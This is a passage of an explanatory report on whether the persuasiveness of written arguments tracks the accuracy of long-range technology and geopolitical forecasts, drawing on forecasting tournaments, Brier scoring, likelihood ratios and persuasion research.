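# Does the persuasiveness of an argument track truth in long-range technology and geopolitical forecasts?

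## What does it mean for persuasiveness to track truth?

Long-range forecasts concern events five or more years ahead, such as how capable artificial intelligence (AI) will be in 2040 or how many countries will have nuclear weapons by then. They usually come with an argument, and for years that argument is most of what a reader has to go on. It is a good guide only if convincing arguments tend to have true conclusions. Psychologists, political scientists and AI researchers have studied parts of this question, mostly with forecasts they could check within months. Few studies cover longer periods. One is *Long range subjective probability* (2016), which scores 5-, 10- and 25-year judgments from 1988 and 1997.

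Forecasts about AI show the practical problem. Two long, widely read arguments published in April 2025 are hard to reconcile. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, described a world that AI transforms within about a decade. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected gradual change, like that brought by electricity. Members of both groups set out their positions later that year in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively, for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, so each thought such AI would more likely than not exist by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that humans would still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

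The next few years may do little to settle the matter. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which the two camps firmly disagreed, and found none. Both camps thought AI might reach the top of the main existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and neither would have been much surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. So whatever happens on those two points will give a reader little new reason to prefer one camp to the other.

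Asking more experts does not remove the difficulty. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI experts gave on average a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to that of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture, and 11% to that of the rise of humans. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. The researchers had 1.7 million words of rationales, the forecasters' written explanations for their probabilities, to analyse. Readers therefore have plenty of arguments but lack a way to know how much weight to give them.

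### Persuasive, well rated and sound

Persuasiveness means how far an argument moves its audience's beliefs toward its conclusion. If readers on average give an event a 20% chance before they read an essay and 35% afterwards, the essay has moved them by 15 percentage points. (A careful experimenter would also question a similar group who had not read it, in case opinion was drifting anyway.)

Researchers often use ratings of how convincing, helpful or well written a text is as a proxy for whether it changes minds, because ratings are easier to collect. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, a study of political messages by large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), cites earlier research finding that people's liking for a message and its power to persuade them often go together, but that a better-liked message does not necessarily change more minds.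 People are also poor at guessing what will persuade others. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), campaign professionals did no better than laypeople at predicting the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. Those messages were about policy, not forecasts 15 years ahead, but the gap between ratings and effects is a measurement problem that applies to forecasts too.

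An argument for a forecast is sound, in the loose sense used here, if its evidence is true and supports the probability that the forecaster gives, whether or not it convinces anyone. In 2003 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe warned against defining features of a message by their effects, and recommended describing messages by their intrinsic features instead. If "strong argument" just means "argument that persuades", then the finding that strong arguments persuade is true by definition. For the same reason, researchers need to measure persuasion and accuracy separately to find out whether persuasive arguments have true conclusions.

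### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers add the squared gaps for both possible answers, which doubles the scores. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) use this older scale, which runs from 0 to 2, in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. On it, a 75% forecast that comes true scores 0.125 instead of 0.0625.

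The rule rewards honesty. Suppose the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster states p. The forecaster's expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error. It is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters cannot expect to gain by reporting a probability higher or lower than the one they believe. The remaining term, q(1 − q), is luck, which skill cannot remove.

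One outcome is weak evidence about the quality of one forecast because luck affects the score. Suppose an event has a true chance of 10%, and a forecaster gives exactly 10%. Nine times in ten the event does not happen and the forecaster scores 0.01. One time in ten it does, and the same forecast scores 0.81. A rival who gave 30% would do worse on average (0.13 against 0.09), but would score 0.49 when the event happened and look like the better forecaster. Anyone who judges a 20-year-old forecast by whether it "came true" risks misjudging it in the same way.

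Over many questions, a forecaster can show calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* explains that about 20% of the outcomes given a probability of 0.20 should occur, about 30% of those given 0.30, and so on. Calibration is not enough by itself, because if a third of the questions in a set resolve "yes", a person who answers 33% to all of them is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling which questions will resolve "yes". The Brier score penalises this lack of information, which is one reason researchers prefer it as an overall measure.

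It can take decades of election results to distinguish a good forecaster from someone who guesses. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, compare a forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time with a pundit who flips a coin. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead, a 12.5% chance of being behind and a 50% chance of being level. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time needs 559 elections.

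Splitting one big event into many small ones doesn't help much either. Grimmer and his co-authors show that if errors across states in the same election have correlation ρ, the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy over N states and T elections is σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T, where σ² is the variance for a single state. Adding states shrinks only the first term. With 50 states, one election and a correlation of 0.5, the 50 results provide about as much information as two independent ones. Election forecasts look ahead by months at most, and the problem is worse for forecasts about 2040. Twenty predictions about AI in that year would probably be largely right or wrong together, and the next results would arrive years later.

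### Correlation, for forecasts and for forecasters

Most of the evidence on arguments and accuracy consists of correlations (r), which range from −1 to 1. An r of 0 means the two quantities have no straight-line relation, and an r of 1 means they rise together exactly along a straight line. The correlation depends heavily on whether researchers measure how well a single forecast did (forecast-level accuracy) or how well one person did on average over many forecasts (forecaster-level accuracy).

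Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) report both figures for the same tournament in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. They used an LLM to score the reasoning in more than 55,000 rationales for geopolitical forecasts and combined the scores into one measure of quality. This measure correlated with accuracy at r = .19 for single forecasts and r = .51 for forecasters. Assuming bell-shaped scores, an r of .19 roughly means that, of two forecasts picked at random, the one with the better-scored rationale is more accurate about 56% of the time. For two forecasters, the figure is about 67%.

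The gap arises mainly because luck averages out. A single result reflects both the forecaster's judgment and chance, the q(1 − q) term, and averaging over many questions reduces the effect of chance but not of judgment. Mellers and her co-authors followed 743 forecasters over two years and found that skill was surprisingly consistent over time. The .19 therefore understates how closely good reasoning goes with good probabilities. But a reader with two essays about 2040 has only one forecast from each writer and can't average out the luck, so the forecast-level figure is the relevant one. That figure also comes from questions that stayed open for weeks or months, which are much easier to forecast.

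### Tracking as a likelihood ratio

An argument's persuasiveness tracks truth if, on average, arguments of its kind are more persuasive when their conclusions are true than when they are false. In *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush (2020) uses a stricter idea of tracking, which requires that a person be likely to believe a claim if it is true and likely not to believe it if it is false. One of her examples shows why the second condition matters. In a factory where one widget in a thousand is defective, Smith approves every widget without looking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but his approval gives no information about whether a particular widget is defective. Jones uses a detector with an error rate of 0.3%, so she is right slightly less often. In a million widgets, though, Smith lets through all 1,000 defective ones and Jones only about 3, although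 she also rejects nearly 3,000 good ones.

In most years, most borders stay where they are and most governments survive, so a commentator who argues eloquently for continuity on every question will usually be right. If they argue just as eloquently when a border does move, their eloquence does not track truth. A high rate of true conclusions among persuasive arguments is therefore not evidence of tracking until we know how persuasive the same people are when they are wrong.

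A likelihood ratio is the standard way to express how well persuasiveness tracks truth. It is the probability that the argument for a claim sounds better than the argument against it if the claim is true, divided by the probability that it sounds better if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, a reader who finds the argument for the claim better should multiply their prior odds on the claim by this ratio.

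Suppose that in disputes of a certain kind the true side sounds better 60% of the time, whichever side that is. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A reader who gives a 20% chance to some dramatic change by 2040 hears both cases and finds the case for the change more convincing. Multiplying the reader's initial odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, by 1.5 gives 0.375, which is a probability of about 27%. Counting gives the same result. Out of 1,000 such claims, 200 are true, and the case for the claim sounds better in 120 of them. It also sounds better in 320 of the 800 that are false. So of the 440 claims with the better-sounding case, 120 are true, or about 27%.

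Few people who read two long essays and found one clearly more convincing would move only seven percentage points. A reader who went from 20% to 70% would be treating the argument as though its likelihood ratio were above 9. Moving from 20% to past even odds would be justified only if the true side sounded better more than 80% of the time. An audience can therefore be right to move toward the more convincing argument and still move much too far.

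The 60% figure also assumes that the true side has the same advantage whether or not change is coming. Dramatic stories may be easier to tell well, which would favor the case for change even when it is wrong. If that case sounds better 60% of the time when change is coming and 55% of the time when it is not, the ratio drops to 1.09, and 20% should become about 21%. Several arguments together can justify a larger shift. Five with a ratio of 1.5 each would take the reader from 20% to about 65%, but only if they are independent. Five essays that rely on the same trend line are closer to one argument than to five.

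### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether good arguments go with accurate forecasts is a question about the texts and the outcomes, not about an audience. Karvetski and his co-authors answer it with a qualified yes for their tournament.

A text may contain useful signs of accuracy while readers attend to something else. In the same tournament, Karvetski and colleagues found that human ratings of rationales depended heavily on length, which had almost no relation to the accuracy of single forecasts. Evidence that an LLM can detect signs of accuracy therefore doesn't show that people detect them too.

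Persuasiveness may track truth less well when speakers are trying to persuade. Tournament forecasters compete on accuracy, so they have little to gain from a rationale that sounds better than their forecast deserves. Someone writing a book or policy paper about 2040 benefits from convincing readers now, and the predictions won't be scored for many years. If readers learn to trust historical base rates, such a writer can choose one that supports the conclusion. The likelihood ratio for a style of argument therefore depends on who is arguing and what they gain by it. It can fall below 1 where skilled advocates are concentrated on the wrong side, and a more convincing argument is then a reason to doubt its conclusion.

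People who oversee AI systems face the same problem when they cannot check a system's advice themselves and have to judge it by the explanation. One proposal is to have two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. It relies on the true answer being easier to argue for, even when both systems are trying to win.

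## Do better-reasoned explanations come with better forecasts?

Well-reasoned explanations tend to come with more accurate forecasts, at least for questions that resolve within about a year. The link is weak for a single forecast and much stronger for a person's average across many forecasts. Most of the evidence comes from tournaments run in the 2010s by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community. Thousands of people gave probabilities for geopolitical events, and many also wrote their reasons.

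### The ACE tournament

The best-known of these tournaments, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), ran for four seasons between 2011 and 2015. According to IARPA's programme page, it aimed to make intelligence forecasts more accurate by collecting, weighting and combining the judgments of many analysts. Five research teams competed, each with its own methods, and the Good Judgment Project won. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, contrasts ACE with Tetlock's earlier study of professional experts, who took part only because he promised them anonymity. Unlike that study, ACE had public winners and losers, so its participants had good reason to try their best to be right.

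One question was whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. On 20 December 2013 a forecaster gave this a 2% chance, reasoning that time was running out and that Kim Jong Un had not shown he was willing to discuss nuclear weapons. Questions like this one stayed open for weeks or months. Forecasters could revise their probabilities as the news changed, and they did not have to give a rationale.

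The Good Judgment Project collected 424,764 rationales on 498 questions, but many contain no reasoning. Forecasters could pick stock phrases from a menu, and one of these, "Affirming prior forecast", appears more than 37,000 times. The ten most common short phrases make up about 175,000 of the rationales.

### Early studies of forecasters' language

Researchers first looked for signs of skill in vocabulary and style. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied 2,284 people who forecast geopolitical events on a public website, Good Judgment Open. The 500 most accurate forecasters wrote longer explanations than the 500 least accurate (an average of 69 words and punctuation marks, against 47). They also hedged more, quoted outside sources more often, used less emotional language and referred more to the past. Software given only the text could identify which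 group a forecaster belonged to about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers instead split all the forecasters into a top and a bottom half, the software was right about 65% of the time.

Even a single explanation helped identify good forecasters about as well as the accuracy of a single forecast did, and it was available before the outcome was known. When Zong and colleagues had their software rank people by the first explanation they wrote, 64 to 67 of the top 100 were in the better half of forecasters. Ranking people by the accuracy of their first forecast gave 62.

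However, when Zong and colleagues compared earnings forecasts by the same person, using notes from 19 financial analysts, the less accurate forecasts contained more uncertain statements. They suggest that skilled people hedge more in general, but that any given person is more likely to be right when they feel sure. Nineteen analysts are too few to settle this, but the result is a warning that a trait that helps identify good forecasters may not help identify which of their forecasts are accurate.

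In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, the preprint of a 2022 journal article, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues tested two habits of reasoning. The first is using a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that gives a base rate. When IARPA asked in 2019 whether North Korea would soon launch a medium-range missile, one forecaster speculated about Kim's need for attention. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, which lets a reader estimate a rough frequency. The second habit, dialectical complexity, is weighing considerations that pull in different directions. Texts that do this contain more "howevers" and fewer "moreovers" than texts that list reasons for only one side.

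The use of comparison classes and dialectical complexity both correlated with accuracy. Among 485 online workers in the 2019 tournament, a forecaster's average accuracy correlated at r = .18 with the use of comparison classes and .20 with dialectical complexity, but only .12 with word count and .11 with giving more reasons. In ACE, the correlations were .32 for comparison classes and .28 for dialectical complexity. What forecasters wrote was also more informative than what they reported doing. In the last ACE season, they could tick a box to say that they had considered a comparison class. Ticking the box correlated with accuracy at .15, while the use of comparison classes as detected by software in their text correlated at .33.

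*FORECAST2023* (Górska, Lawrence and Reed, 2024) examines arguments more closely than a count of "howevers" can. Trained analysts mapped how the claims in 205 rationales from the 2019 tournament support or contradict one another. They found 968 links of support and only 74 of conflict, so these forecasters mostly argued for their conclusions and seldom raised objections. Górska and colleagues did not test whether an argument's structure is related to accuracy, leaving that to later work.

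### Sixty patterns and one score

The 2026 study by Karvetski and colleagues is the most thorough test so far. The researchers kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463 pairs of forecasts and rationales on 368 questions. They then defined sixty patterns of reasoning in plain language and predicted whether each would go with better forecasts, worse forecasts or neither. For example, they expected "Simplification Bias", which means reducing a complex situation to a simplistic view, to go with worse forecasts.

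OpenAI's GPT-4o scored every rationale on every pattern, giving 0 if the pattern was absent, 1 if the evidence was partial or mixed and 2 if it was clear. Its input included the rationale, the question, the rules for resolving the question, the date and the forecaster's probability. The scoring cost about $400.

To measure the accuracy of a single forecast, the researchers compared it with the median of up to 11 recent forecasts by other people:

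accuracy = crowd's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

A positive number means the forecaster beat the crowd, which happened 43% of the time. This comparison accounts for some questions being easier than others.

Finally, the researchers combined the patterns into one score. They dropped ten patterns that almost never appeared and used a form of regression called LASSO, which gives each remaining pattern a weight and sets the weight to zero if the pattern adds little. They fitted the weights on four-fifths of the questions, scored the rationales for the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every rationale had a score. This way, a question's outcome did not influence the scores of its own rationales. For comparison, they applied the same procedure to word count and 122 measures from older text-analysis software.

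The new score correlates with accuracy at .19 for single forecasts and .51 for forecasters, compared with .06 and .39 for the older measures. The table shows some of the patterns with the largest weights. Weights are comparable only within a column because the two columns use different accuracy scales. A dash means the pattern received no weight.

| Pattern | Meaning | Weight, single forecasts | Weight, forecasters |
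|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and Rationale Align | The probability fits the argument and its level of certainty | +.023 | +.046 |
| Inevitable or Impossible | Describes the outcome as inevitable or impossible | +.011 | +.014 |
| Timing | Takes account of the time left before the deadline | +.001 | +.032 |
| Teaming Agree | Agrees with a point made by a teammate | +.003 | +.025 |
| Extreme Confidence | States that the event will or will not happen, or is nearly certain | −.019 | – |
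| Confirmation Bias | Gives evidence for a favoured outcome without looking for evidence for others | −.010 | −.017 |
| Simplification Bias | Reduces a complex situation to a simplistic view | −.005 | −.036 |
| Forecast and Rationale Misalign | The probability does not fit the argument | −.005 | −.031 |
| Inside View | Considers only the present case and ignores precedents | – | −.027 |

The researchers expected most of this. Of the 23 patterns that clearly correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts, 21 did so in the predicted direction. Of the 36 that clearly correlated with forecasters' overall accuracy, 34 did. One exception was complaining that a situation is too complex to forecast, which correlated with slightly better accuracy.

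"Extreme Confidence" counts against a forecast while "Inevitable or Impossible" counts in its favour, which is odd because their definitions overlap. The two weights are hard to interpret together because each shows what a pattern adds when the others stay the same. Perhaps some events were almost impossible before the deadline, and forecasters who said so were right. Either way, a reader can't judge a forecast just by counting its confident phrases.

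Causal explanations, which make up much of the typical essay about the future, appeared in 77% of rationales but did not help, receiving small negative weights. Statistical reasoning appeared in only 19% and received a weight close to zero. Base rates may still be useful, because LASSO often gives most of the weight to one of several overlapping patterns, and the earlier study found that using comparison classes was associated with greater accuracy.

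### How small is a correlation of .19?

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one quantity that a linear relationship with the other accounts for. That share is about 4% for single forecasts (.19² ≈ .036) and about 26% for forecasters (.51² ≈ .26).

Much of the other 96% is luck. Suppose the true chance of an event is 20%, a forecaster says exactly 20%, and the crowd says 30%. If the event does not happen, the forecaster wins by 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05. If it does happen, the forecaster loses by 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15. The average advantage is

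0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.01

while the standard deviation of the result is 0.08, eight times as large.

Other predictors of a single forecast's accuracy are no better than the text score. Karvetski and colleagues fitted the score's weights on one season and tested them on the next, where the score correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at .16 on average. The correlation was .13, or less than 2% of the variance, for both the forecaster's accuracy in the previous season and the typical size of the forecaster's revisions (more accurate people tend to revise in smaller steps).

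The order changes when the aim is to find good forecasters. Past accuracy then comes first (r = .70), followed by the size of revisions (.57) and the text score (.55). Where a good track record is available, it is therefore a better guide than the writing. Few people have the right kind of track record for forecasts 15 years ahead, so the text is more valuable there. But the weights come from thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, and fitting them to 15-year forecasts would require a large collection of old ones with written reasons.

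### Better at finding weak forecasts than the best ones

The text score is mainly useful for spotting poor work. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score. Average accuracy rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third, so forecasts with the worst-scored rationales were well below the crowd's standard. Accuracy barely rose after that, gaining 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. Across forecasters, rather than individual forecasts, accuracy kept rising further up the scale, although the largest gain was again at the bottom.

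Experienced analysts who write long essays about 2040 will probably avoid the worst faults, such as relying on gut feeling or giving a probability that contradicts their own argument. If two such essays are both in the flat part of the curve, the score will be less useful for deciding which to believe than you would expect from a correlation of .19.

A test with crowd forecasts gave a similar result. The researchers took the first thirty forecasts on a question, kept the ten or twenty with the best-scored rationales, and compared their average with that of all thirty. Selecting forecasts this way improved accuracy only a little, especially when the researchers used the median, probably because a median already limits the influence of a few bad forecasts. Selecting forecasters by their past accuracy, or by the average quality of all their rationales, worked better.

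### Do the patterns work on new questions?

GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, long after the ACE questions had resolved. The data might therefore have included the answers, leading GPT-4o to give better scores to the rationales for forecasts that came true. To check, Karvetski and colleagues applied the weights from ACE, unchanged, to a Forecasting Research Institute study with 24 questions that resolved in summer 2025, after the training data ended.

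The new study also had different forecasters and a different format. Participants estimated quantities by giving three values, which they thought the outcome had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Across 42,809 rationales, the score correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at r = .16. Among the 2,221 people with at least ten rationales, the correlation was .46. Both figures are only a little lower than in ACE, so memory of the outcomes cannot explain most of the result. The score was again best at identifying weak forecasts.

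The choice of AI model made little difference. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of GPT-4o, the ACE correlations were .15 and .54. The instructions mattered more. When the researchers had GPT-4o score one pattern at a time instead of all sixty together, only 60% of its scores stayed the same. It then marked 497 of a sample of 500 rationales as showing clear evidence that the probability did not fit the argument, which can't be right. The scores are usable as a set, but an individual score for one pattern is not very reliable.

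### From short questions to long-range essays

All these forecasts concerned events at most about a year away, and some of the most useful patterns depend on that. A forecaster who notices that only 12 days remain has an excellent reason to expect no change, but someone writing about 2040 can't use that reasoning. "Teaming Agree" applies only where teammates share a website. "Forecast and Rationale Align" requires a stated probability, which many books and policy papers never give. Nobody has shown that the remaining patterns would be as useful for forecasts over 15 years.

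The texts were also very short, and the median ACE rationale had only 35 words, so a clear reference to a base rate took up much of it. A 10,000-word report can include a base rate, a counterargument and a list of unlikely events without any of them affecting its conclusion, so almost every report of that length might get full marks on a scale from 0 to 2.

Correlations also do not show that better reasoning causes better forecasts, because able and hard-working people may both write better explanations and make better forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues point out that forecasters may leave their real reasons out of a rationale or add new ones after the fact.

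In an ACE experiment, training changed forecasters' rationales more clearly than it changed their accuracy. The organisers randomly chose some forecasters for training in probability, which included using comparison classes and avoiding overconfidence. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who received the training with 199 who did not. The trained group's rationales contained more statistical reasoning and more facts, but the two groups were almost equally accurate (−0.12 and −0.13 on the standardised scale, where higher is better). A comparison of about 400 people could easily miss a small benefit, and Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues did find one in a larger ACE sample.

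In another ACE experiment, run in the last season, the organisers judged some forecasters by how well their rationales followed the training guidelines instead of by their accuracy. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues report that this added about 21 words per rationale, while training added 16. Both increased the use of comparison classes by about the same amount. But judging the rationales improved accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for training. Forecasters who knew their reasoning would be graded therefore showed more of the visible signs of good reasoning, but their forecasts improved little.

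Unlike advocates, these forecasters had no reason to favour a particular conclusion. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues recommend testing the same signs on arguments between foreign-policy hawks and doves, and on media commentary, where writers often mix analysis with advocacy.

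## Can readers tell which explanations to believe?

Readers who judge forecasts by their written explanations do only slightly better than chance at picking the accurate ones. Accurate forecasts do little good if nobody believes them, a problem that *Do People Listen to Cassandra?* (2025) names after the prophet in Greek myth whose true warnings everyone ignored. In the largest tests, Karvetski and colleagues compared people's ratings of explanations with the accuracy of the forecasts. The ratings correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at .07 in one data set and .19 in another.

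### How forecasters rated each other's reasoning

The first set of ratings comes from the last ACE season. The organisers showed some of the rationales as "tips" to forecasters on a parallel website, who rated how useful each one was from 1 to 5. These raters knew the subject, since they had already forecast the same questions themselves. They also had a checklist from the tournament's training, which covered habits such as using comparison classes, considering other perspectives and allowing for unlikely events. They saw each rationale but not the probability that went with it.

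Karvetski and colleagues analysed 58,104 of these ratings, covering 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings each. A rationale's average rating had a correlation of .07 with the accuracy of the individual forecast. If the scores are bell-shaped, the better-rated of two forecasts is more accurate about 52% of the time. The patterns that GPT-4o scored in the same rationales correlated more strongly with accuracy, at .23, which corresponds to about 57%.

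That comparison is a little unfair to the raters, because only GPT-4o could check whether the probability fitted the argument, which was one of the best signs of a good forecast. Readers of a policy paper that states no probability can't check this either, so the raters' result may better predict how those readers would do.

Ratings were more informative about people than about single forecasts. Among 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales each, a person's average rating correlated with their average accuracy at .40. The correlation for the AI-scored patterns was .50, but the difference could be chance. Among all 409 forecasters with at least one rated rationale, the correlations were .26 for ratings and .42 for the AI-scored patterns, a clear difference.

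Like the AI-scored patterns, the ratings were mostly useful for identifying poor work. When the researchers sorted the forecasts into nine groups by rating, average accuracy rose from −0.10 in the lowest group to −0.05 in the third, but it did not clearly improve across the middle three groups or across the top three. A reader who preferred one of two competent-looking rationales would learn almost nothing from that preference about which forecast was more accurate.

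### What the raters rewarded

Length was one of the best predictors of a high rating. The square root of a rationale's word count (which counts each extra word less as the text gets longer) correlated at .62 with its average rating but at −.03 with the forecast's accuracy. Relying on facts was about as good a predictor, at .64. A model that combined length with the AI-scored patterns predicted ratings at .74. Readers' ratings are therefore much easier to predict than the accuracy of forecasts.

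Raters' preferences for individual patterns were mostly sensible. Concrete reasoning and attention to timing went with better ratings and better forecasts, while relying on gut feeling went with worse ratings and forecasts. Across all the patterns, the correlation between how much raters liked a pattern and how well it predicted accuracy was .45.

The raters misjudged how much weight to give each pattern. When Karvetski and colleagues put all the patterns and length into one regression, length had the largest weight for ratings but a small negative weight for accuracy. Extreme confidence had the largest weight for accuracy, and that weight was negative, but the raters hardly penalised it. The correlation between the two sets of weights was only .06.

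Favouring long explanations makes more sense for judging forecasters than for judging individual forecasts. In the full ACE sample, the square root of word count correlated with forecasters' average accuracy at .24, perhaps because diligent people write more. But knowing this may not help a reader decide which of a good forecaster's forecasts to trust.

Raters also disagreed with one another. The scores that two raters gave to the same rationales correlated at only .33 on average. This does not explain the .07, however, because each rationale had about 11 ratings and the average of 11 is fairly stable. If k is the number of ratings and r the correlation between raters, the standard formula for the reliability of an average gives

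kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) = (11 × 0.33) / (1 + 10 × 0.33) ≈ 0.84

where 1 would mean no noise at all. The raters as a group had a fairly consistent view of what a useful rationale looks like, but it had little to do with accuracy. A reader on their own does not have the benefit of averaging. On the same assumptions, one rater's scores would correlate with the accuracy of single forecasts at about .04.

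### Better results in a second study

Readers did better in the Forecasting Research Institute study whose questions resolved in summer 2025. Participants rated how helpful other people's rationales were for updating their own forecasts. Across 42,809 rationales, the average rating correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at .19, slightly above the .16 for the AI-scored patterns. Accuracy rose across the whole range of ratings, so readers could to some extent tell good forecasts from average ones. But the ratings correlated less strongly than the patterns with forecasters' average accuracy (.33 against .46).

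It is not clear why the readers improved. They still favoured long texts, and the square root of word count correlated with their ratings at .53, more strongly than any of the AI-scored patterns. People may read more critically when deciding whether to change their own forecast than when grading someone else's work against a checklist. The type of question may also matter. These forecasters estimated quantities, so a near miss scored better than a wild guess. Luck plays a larger part in yes-or-no questions, which have only two outcomes. Karvetski and colleagues did not test either explanation.

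### Ratings and changed minds

Neither study measured persuasion. A reader may find a rationale useful because it mentions a fact they had missed, and still keep the same forecast. The ACE raters could revise their forecasts after rating a tip. Those revisions would be a much more direct test of persuasion, but Karvetski and colleagues analysed only the ratings.

An experiment on political canvassing suggests that speakers can win people's approval without becoming more persuasive. In *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*, canvassers talked to people about whether unauthorised immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state residents pay. Some told a personal story about an undocumented immigrant, and some practised careful, nonjudgmental listening. The story changed attitudes, and the change lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and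 feel less defensive, but it did not make the story more persuasive.

In *Improving geopolitical forecasts with 100 brains and one computer*, Shinitzky, Shemesh and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring persuasion. They ran a forecasting contest that produced 1,530 forecasts with written rationales, and trained software to predict which forecasts would turn out right. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the contest had 153 participants and ten questions about events one to four months away, and that outside evaluators rated how convincing each rationale was. The software used these ratings along with more than 40 other features.

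The strongest predictors were how extreme the probability was and how far it lay from the group's average, followed by the language of the rationale. The convincingness ratings were not among the strongest. With only ten questions, though, a few surprising outcomes could have changed the order.

Martin's own analysis of 694,442 ACE forecasts also favours the group's average. A weighted average of recent forecasts, which gave more weight to people who had been accurate and who updated often, predicted outcomes better than models that added details about each individual forecast. Where such an average exists, a reader probably has little reason to look for the most convincing individual. For events in 2040, though, the average would have to rely on track records from much shorter-term questions.

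In a survey experiment reported in *The effects of forecasts on the accuracy and precision of expectations*, Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues showed people real forecasts of the 2022 French presidential election. The forecasts changed people's expectations, and the direction of the change depended partly on how the researchers presented them.

### Why length, source and fluency persuade

Judging an argument on its merits takes effort and knowledge. Persuasion researchers have found that people are more likely to do it when the issue affects them and they know enough to follow the reasoning. Otherwise they rely more on simple cues, such as who is speaking or how many reasons there are.

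Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman tested this in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981). They had college students listen to a proposal that all seniors should pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some students heard strong arguments and others heard weak ones. Some believed the proposal came from a national commission on higher education, and others believed it came from a class at a local high school. The researchers also told half of the students that the exam might begin the following year, and the other half that it might begin in ten years. Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have left long before it began responded mainly to the source.

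Many readers have little immediate reason to read a forecast about 2040 closely, because the date is so far away. Someone who has to decide now whether to build a power station has more reason to. But even a careful reader needs to know the subject, and few people can check a long technical argument about computing power or missile defence for themselves.

Length works in a similar way. In a later experiment (1984), Petty and Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments for a proposal. Students with little at stake agreed more when they got nine, even if the arguments were weak. Students with more at stake agreed more with nine strong arguments than with three, but less with nine weak arguments than with three.

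This account does not fit the ACE raters very well. They knew the questions and had their own forecasts to improve, yet they still rated longer texts higher. The checklist may partly explain this, because a rationale needs more words to cover more of the checklist's items. It can't be the whole explanation, since readers in the 2025 study favoured longer texts without the checklist.

People also tend to believe statements that are easy to process. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read. This shows that ease of reading can affect belief by itself, but the experiment used short statements of fact, so we can infer little from it about how much good prose helps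 a 50-page forecast.

Cues such as expertise and length are sometimes informative. Experts know more than schoolchildren about university exams, and a long explanation sometimes reflects a lot of work. But a cue stays useful only while it is hard to fake, and length is now easy to fake because an AI model can produce a 10,000-word report in minutes.

Paying attention to content doesn't guarantee that readers find the truth either. In this line of research, a "strong" argument usually means one that produced favourable thoughts in other students when the researchers tested it beforehand. This is the circularity O'Keefe warned about. The experiments show that attentive people respond to arguments that attentive people find good, but they can't show whether the conclusions were true, because the question of whether seniors should take an exam has no known answer.

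### Arguments for wrong answers

To test whether arguments help people recognise the truth, researchers need questions with known answers. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, used 100 multiple-choice questions from two tests of common sense, one about social situations and one about general knowledge. For each question, they took the right answer and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write arguments for and against each. People then rated how plausible an answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one or both arguments. Ratings without any argument came from an earlier study of the same questions.

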